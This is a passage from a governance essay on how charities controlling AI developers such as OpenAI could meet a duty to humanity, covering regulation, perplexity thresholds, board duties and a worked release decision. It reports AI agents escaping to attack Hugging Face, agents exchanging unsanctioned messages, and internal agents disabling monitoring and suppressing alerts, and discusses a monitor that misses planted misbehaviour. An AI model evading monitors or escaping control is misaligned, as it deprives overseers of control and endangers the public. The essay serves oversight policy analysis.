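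Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a better model. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites, and members voted roughly in proportion to their investment. The American member began with about 61 percent of the votes, which gave the leading country a good reason to join. Weighting votes by investment is much more practical than giving nearly 200 states equal votes, but it leaves poor countries with little say, so the objection about legitimacy still applies. Intelsat also became a private company in 2001, which shows that an internationally owned body can be privatised, much as a charity can be converted into a for-profit company.

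A single laboratory would also concentrate power and error. With several laboratories, one may notice a danger that the others missed, and a coup at one leaves the others in place. Bengio proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories under several governments for roughly this reason. But each additional laboratory gives thieves another place to steal a model from and adds competitive pressure. The choice between one laboratory and several depends on whether an accident or an abuse of power is the greater danger, and there is very little evidence for estimating either.

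### Does the owner matter if everyone has to follow the same rules?

Regulation is less ambitious than ownership, but it reaches every developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 4.9 percent. If a charity that never caused disasters took over one of the companies, the chance would fall to about 3.9 percent. A rule that cut each company's chance by a fifth, to 0.8 percent, would have the same effect.

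OpenAI has itself argued for common rules. On November 30, 2026, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise only as safety methods and human abilities improved, because even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, might escape their control if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

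The company's main argument is about competition. It said that pausing work on its most capable models in September had been expensive, and that it made such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic likewise won't slow its development much unless the whole industry does, though its six-week delay shows that it will slow down a little alone. So two companies with very different structures both want rules that would reduce what a company loses by being cautious. If they mean it, neither expects its own charity or trust to solve the problem of competition.

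OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns each piece of a passage a probability based on the pieces before it. For N pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N) raised to the power −1/N. Lower is better. A model that gave every piece a probability of one quarter would score 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

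A model's perplexity score depends on how it divides the text. If a model treats a word as one piece and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another model splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4, the word is just as likely, but the perplexity is 4. Regulators would therefore need a common test text and a common unit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders can't check them.

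The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei went further the same day, calling for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. A voluntary standard wouldn't answer the objection about legitimacy, because the companies would still set the limits on their own power. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik has dismissed the industry's earlier proposals for regulation as amounting to self-regulation.

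Even a binding law can leave the important choices to the company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Not For Private Gain reports that the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with this law and with European rules is narrower than the company's voluntary policy. The framework largely covers models released to the public, while the voluntary policy also covers models OpenAI uses internally. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased. A careful owner could still hold the company to the stronger voluntary policy, but an ordinary investor would have less reason to.

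Owners can also influence which laws exist. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. He said at a Wall Street Journal technology conference that people had come to see the fund as opposed to safety, according to Mint. The money was the couple's own, so the Foundation couldn't have forbidden the first donation. But the Foundation appoints the board that decides whether OpenAI itself lobbies for or against a safety law. If the public's protection depends on regulation, a charity's best use of its control may be to stop its company from opposing it.

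Strict enough rules would make it matter less who owns an AI company, as they do for companies that make medicines. A regulator that tested every frontier model, inspected laboratories and could forbid a release would take over most of the SSC's work. Until such a regulator exists, people at the company decide what to build. Afterwards they would still decide whatever its rules didn't cover, including what to tell inspectors. No regulator could have known in May 2026 that OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages unless the company's staff had understood what they were seeing and reported it.

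## What would a board have to do to meet a duty to humanity?

Even under strict rules, a charity's directors would make many decisions that no regulator sees. Judges rarely overrule such decisions on their merits, so meeting the duty depends mainly on what directors find out beforehand and their reasons for acting.

Directors can breach their duty by not finding out about serious risks. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a Delaware Supreme Court case, arose from a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. Blue Bell's managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but its board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no requirement that managers report on it. The court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. The board of a charity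 whose purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone could hardly expect a lower standard for the safety of its models.

### Releasing a model

Before a release, directors need to know what the model can do, how reliable the tests were and who would be hurt if the safeguards failed. They can't learn all of this from a risk label. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra counts as "Critical" because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A director deciding on Astra would also have to ask how long hospitals and power companies would need to fix such flaws.

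Directors may count every benefit to the public, including any safety benefit of the release. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that broad access helps more people build defences against AI's dangers. According to the Los Angeles Times, they compared this to making cars safer through better roads and seat-belt laws instead of stopping people from driving. The argument works only if the model helps defenders more than attackers, and a board can ask experts to test whether it does.

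When deciding whether to approve a model, directors may not count a higher share price or the prestige of being first. They would breach their duty if they believed a model was dangerous but approved it because a competitor was about to take customers. They would also breach it by approving a model without reading the safety report, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A board needs such a bar in writing before the test results arrive, because otherwise managers can lower it for a model they want to sell.

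### Pausing training

Directors have to decide in advance which events during a training run managers must report and which ones stop the run automatically. Unlike a release, a training run has no set date by which managers must ask for approval, and it continues until somebody stops it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for containing models during research, monitoring them when staff use them internally, and preventing misuse after release. A board that meets only to approve releases would miss the first two stages. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents before the Hugging Face attack. During that period, a board could have required any run to stop when an agent reached the internet without permission, and to stay stopped until the safety committee had a written explanation.

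When deciding whether to pause a dangerous run, directors may consider the cost of idle computers, since the charity could use the money elsewhere, and whether anyone would learn anything from a pause. But they may not keep the run going because a pause would alarm investors before a share sale. Directors would usually breach their duty by doing nothing, for example by reading three reports of escaped agents and asking no questions.

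### Helping a rival

Not For Private Gain notes that the restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to use the Charter as its principles, so the stop-and-assist commitment still applies. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right and competitors are only months behind, several of them may already have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. The Charter gives those odds as an example of what would trigger the commitment, so directors can't treat it as a distant problem.

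To keep a promise to stop competing with a more careful rival and help it instead, the board would need to know how close the rival was to AGI, whether it was really more careful, and whether help would make it safer or only faster. The rival has good reason to hide much of this, but the two companies could agree beforehand to let a trusted outside assessor compare them in confidence. An agreement between leading developers to stop competing could also break competition law, so the board would need legal advice, and perhaps a government's approval, long before it had to act.

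Directors may consider whether a combined project would have too much power and whether their own researchers would go along with it. They must not refuse because they want their own company to build AGI or because their shares would lose value. They would breach their duty if they never asked whether the trigger had been met, or if they gave the rival the charity's technology without binding the rival to use it safely.

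### Selling control and spending money

A board considering giving up control needs an independent estimate of what that control is worth to the public, not only to a buyer, and needs to know whether the charity could ever get it back. Directors may exchange control for something that serves the mission better, but not for something that mainly helps the company sell shares. They should be especially careful with small changes, such as letting ordinary shareholders elect one director, because several can add up to a sale of control. For each one, the board should compare the powers the charity would have left with those it had at the beginning.

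A proposal that OpenAI reportedly made shows how questions of control, wealth and conflicts of interest can overlap. Under the proposal, AI companies would each give the US government a 5 percent stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't clarified whether its share would come from new stock or from existing holdings, such as the OpenAI Foundation's. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5 percent is worth $62.5 billion, and the Foundation would bear that whole cost if the stake came from its own stock. If OpenAI issued new stock instead, a Foundation with a 26 percent stake would lose about $16 billion, and the other shareholders would bear the rest.

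The first version would save OpenAI's investors about $46 billion at the charity's expense, though neither version would affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors. A director who also sits on the company's board has a conflict of interest. A board that approved the first version without independent advice, and without getting anything for the mission in return, would probably breach its duty.

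With ordinary grants too, directors need to know what each one is likely to achieve and how soon the danger it addresses could arrive. A safety study that would finish in 2035 is worth little to people who expect AGI in 2027. Directors may favor urgent work and hold back some money until they find good uses for it. But they must not choose grants to improve the company's reputation or leave money unspent because nobody has time to think about it.

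### One case: a model that is harder to monitor

Suppose an AI developer that belongs to a charity has finished a new model, and its managers want to release it on Monday. The model has passed every threshold in the company's safety policy. A rival will release a similar model in two weeks, and medical researchers are eager to use this one. (All the figures below are invented.)

The developer uses a second AI system to monitor the model by reading what the model writes as it works. To test the monitor, engineers plant 100 known examples of misbehaviour and count how many it catches. It caught 95 with the last model but catches only 80 with the new one, so it now misses four times as many. The managers leave this out of their one-page summary because none of the company's thresholds covers monitoring.

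The problem is realistic. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI found in October 2026 that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later, OpenAI published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

Weak monitoring also makes the other test results less reliable. If the monitor catches only 80 percent of dangerous acts and caught eight during testing, the model probably committed about ten. The directors should therefore ask whether the model would still have passed every threshold if the monitor had caught them all.

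Their experts estimate that releasing the model to everyone immediately would carry a 0.3 percent chance of a disaster that kills a million people. Two months of work on the monitor would cut this to 0.1 percent, but four more months would cut it only to 0.09 percent. The model's medical uses would save 500 lives a month. Giving medical researchers supervised access immediately would save 400 of those lives and add 0.02 percentage points to the risk.

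| Choice | Expected deaths from a disaster | Expected deaths from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Wait two months | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wait two months, with early access for medical researchers | 1,200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Wait six months | 900 | 3,000 | 3,900 |

Waiting six months is the most cautious choice in the table and also the worst, because it leads to more expected deaths than releasing the model at once. A duty to humanity covers the patients the model would save as much as the possible victims of a disaster. Another month of waiting is justified only while r × L is greater than B, where r is the reduction in the chance of disaster that month, L is the number of people a disaster would kill, and B is the number of lives the model would save in a month. In each of the first two months, r × L is 1,000 and B is 500. After that,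 r × L falls to 25, so more waiting is not justified.

Nobody can reliably tell a 0.3 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk, but the directors can ask how much a delay would reduce the risk. If they wait two months, 1,000 people will die, so waiting is worthwhile if the work on the monitor cuts the chance of killing a million people by more than 0.1 percentage points. Engineers can discuss that reduction more usefully than they can guess the total risk, because it depends on particular repairs.

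The answer depends heavily on how bad the disaster could be. If it could kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by one in eight million would be enough to justify the wait. For dangers like that, the duty comes close to requiring maximum caution, but only while waiting reduces the danger. If nobody repairs or tests anything during the two-month delay, patients die in the meantime and the risk stays the same.

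In September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Taken literally, this would rule out releasing any powerful model, because no test can reduce the chance of disaster to zero. It makes more sense as a warning against accepting such a risk for profit.

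The rival's plans matter less than the managers think. If the rival's model arrives in two weeks and can provide 60 percent of the medical benefit, waiting two months would lead to about 550 deaths instead of 1,000. The rival's release therefore reduces the harm of the delay to patients, though it increases the loss to shareholders, which the directors can't count. They may count a loss of influence or of money for safety research, but they should ask for evidence, such as a forecast of how many customers would leave and how many would come back. The race objection is stronger when the first system to arrive determines everything that follows, which seems unlikely for two similar models released about six weeks apart.

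On these figures, the board should wait two months and give medical researchers early access. It should also write down what would end the delay, for example that the monitor again catches 95 of 100 planted examples and that an outside tester gets the same result. If the repairs fail, the directors would have to use what they had learned to compare their choices again, since neither releasing the model nor waiting longer would automatically be right.

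A board that approved Monday's release based on the one-page summary would have breached its duty of care. A board could also breach its duty of loyalty by waiting six months, if the directors delayed mainly to protect their reputations. The public would blame them for a disaster, but nobody would trace a late cure back to them. Directors who delayed for this reason would be serving themselves, which would be much harder to prove than a bribe.

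### What the board would need

The directors in this example could decide well only because they knew about the 80 planted examples. In practice, someone would have to find that figure and have a reason to report it. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposes an audit team that would work inside the company but report to the board, independently of management. The team would check whether the company's safety procedures worked and hear concerns from staff. At a charity, the safety committee should hire these auditors and set their pay, so that they don't depend on the managers they check.

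The committee's staff would also need access to the original data. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is letting outside assessors see model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to its engineers. A company that can give outsiders this access can hardly claim that its own charity's staff must rely on summaries.

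Most of the charity's directors should have no seat on the company's board, no shares in the company and no business with it. The Danish evidence suggests that one or two shared directors can still be useful, because they know what the company is planning. The charity also needs its own lawyers, because a lawyer who advises both boards can't easily tell the charity to block a sale that the company wants.

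Once the nonprofit's directors decide to stop the work, they need the power to stop it themselves. If they can only choose the company's directors, as the lawyer Tyler Whitmer warned in Wiblin's *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)* (2025), they have to hope that those directors will stop it.

In Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general, the UCLA law professor Michael Dorff, Whitmer and others proposed that the company's certificate of incorporation put the mission above every other interest. They also proposed that either the charity have the power to dismiss the company's directors and executives, or an outside body enforce the mission at least as independently and strongly as the attorneys general did. The October 2025 agreements adopted part of this proposal, putting the mission first only on safety and security and letting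 the Foundation dismiss directors but not executives.

A legal power to halt a release also has to work in practice. An engineer who gets conflicting instructions from the chief executive and the safety committee should already know which to follow. The company could also design its systems so that nobody can release a model to customers without a code from the committee.

The events of November 2023 showed that a board must also plan for resistance. It needs a successor, an explanation for the staff, and written promises from major suppliers to keep the computers running during a dispute. It could also promise employees that a safety delay won't take away their next chance to sell shares. Each of these would weaken a threat the 2023 board faced, though no plan could force hundreds of researchers to stay.

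If a board published the reasons for its decisions, outsiders could better judge whether the directors had considered the right things. In a 2017 interview quoted by Latsonas, Altman said that "the only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole". Eight billion people can't question a board, but some of them could read its reasons for releasing a model and point out whom it had overlooked. If directors disagreed, the minority should be able to publish its reasons too.

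Finally, someone outside the company must be able to act if the directors ignore these requirements. Attorneys general already can, but they are few and busy. The letter Dorff signed left open who an alternative enforcer might be. Delaware law lets a company put almost any rule about its management that doesn't conflict with state law into its certificate of incorporation, so the certificate could perhaps give another charity the right to take the directors to court. That charity would need its own money and experts, and it should have no business ties to any AI developer.

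### Eight disclosures

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI Group to cover eight subjects in its first annual report on the mission:

- which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions, including the wording of the contract that defines them
- when and how the SSC has used its authority, including before the Hugging Face attack and over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon
- how much money, staff and technology the SSC has received
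- how the company told the SSC about safety incidents, and what the committee did
- how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts, and whether the Foundation has its own lawyers
- whether OpenAI still accepts the stop-and-assist commitment, and how it has prepared to keep it
- whether the powers of the Foundation and the SSC would survive a stock-market listing
- which directors count as independent, and by what standard

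This list is good because most of the answers would be checkable facts. If the SSC had only two staff members, for example, a staff count would reveal that, while a claim of "appropriate resources" could conceal it. The critics also want specific numbers so that they can compare one year with the next. The most useful answers would probably be about past incidents, since they would show whether warnings reached the committee in time for it to act.

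The list should also cover how the board would respond if staff or investors resisted a decision, though OpenAI couldn't publish every detail of such a plan without making it less effective. Another weakness is that the company describes how well the charity supervises it, because the agreements require OpenAI Group, not the Foundation, to produce the report. The Foundation could solve this by publishing a report written by its own staff.

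### Cost, secrecy and speed

Fifty specialists at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which is a lot for most charities but only about 0.03 percent of the $167 billion in assets that the Foundation reported for 2025. Delaying models is a more serious concern, because delays can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. But a board with good staff should delay fewer safe models, because it can distinguish them from dangerous ones sooner.

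The need for secrecy is a stronger objection. A published account of a security flaw could help criminals use it, and competitors could learn from the details of a test. But the board could publish most of its reasons after engineers had fixed the flaw. The Federal Reserve similarly publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. OpenAI has included disclosure periods in its rules for outside assessors. It has also decided to publish its models' perplexity scores, although they are commercially sensitive, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. An attorney general could review in confidence anything too dangerous to publish at all. None of the eight disclosures would require OpenAI to reveal how to build or attack a model.

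The hardest objection to answer is that a board would act too slowly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and a committee of part-time directors might need that long to arrange a meeting. The board could let a safety officer on duty stop any training run or test immediately, and require the committee's consent only to restart it. OpenAI has asked California to require shutdown controls, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

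An officer with this power would sometimes stop work over a false alarm. Ten false alarms a year, each stopping work for a day, would take up about 3 percent of the year, which a developer could probably tolerate. If the committee took two weeks to restart work each time, the same ten alarms would stop work for nearly five months, and managers would start looking for ways around the officer. The committee therefore has to be ready to meet at short notice, and its members would need to treat the job more like full-time work than most charity directors do.
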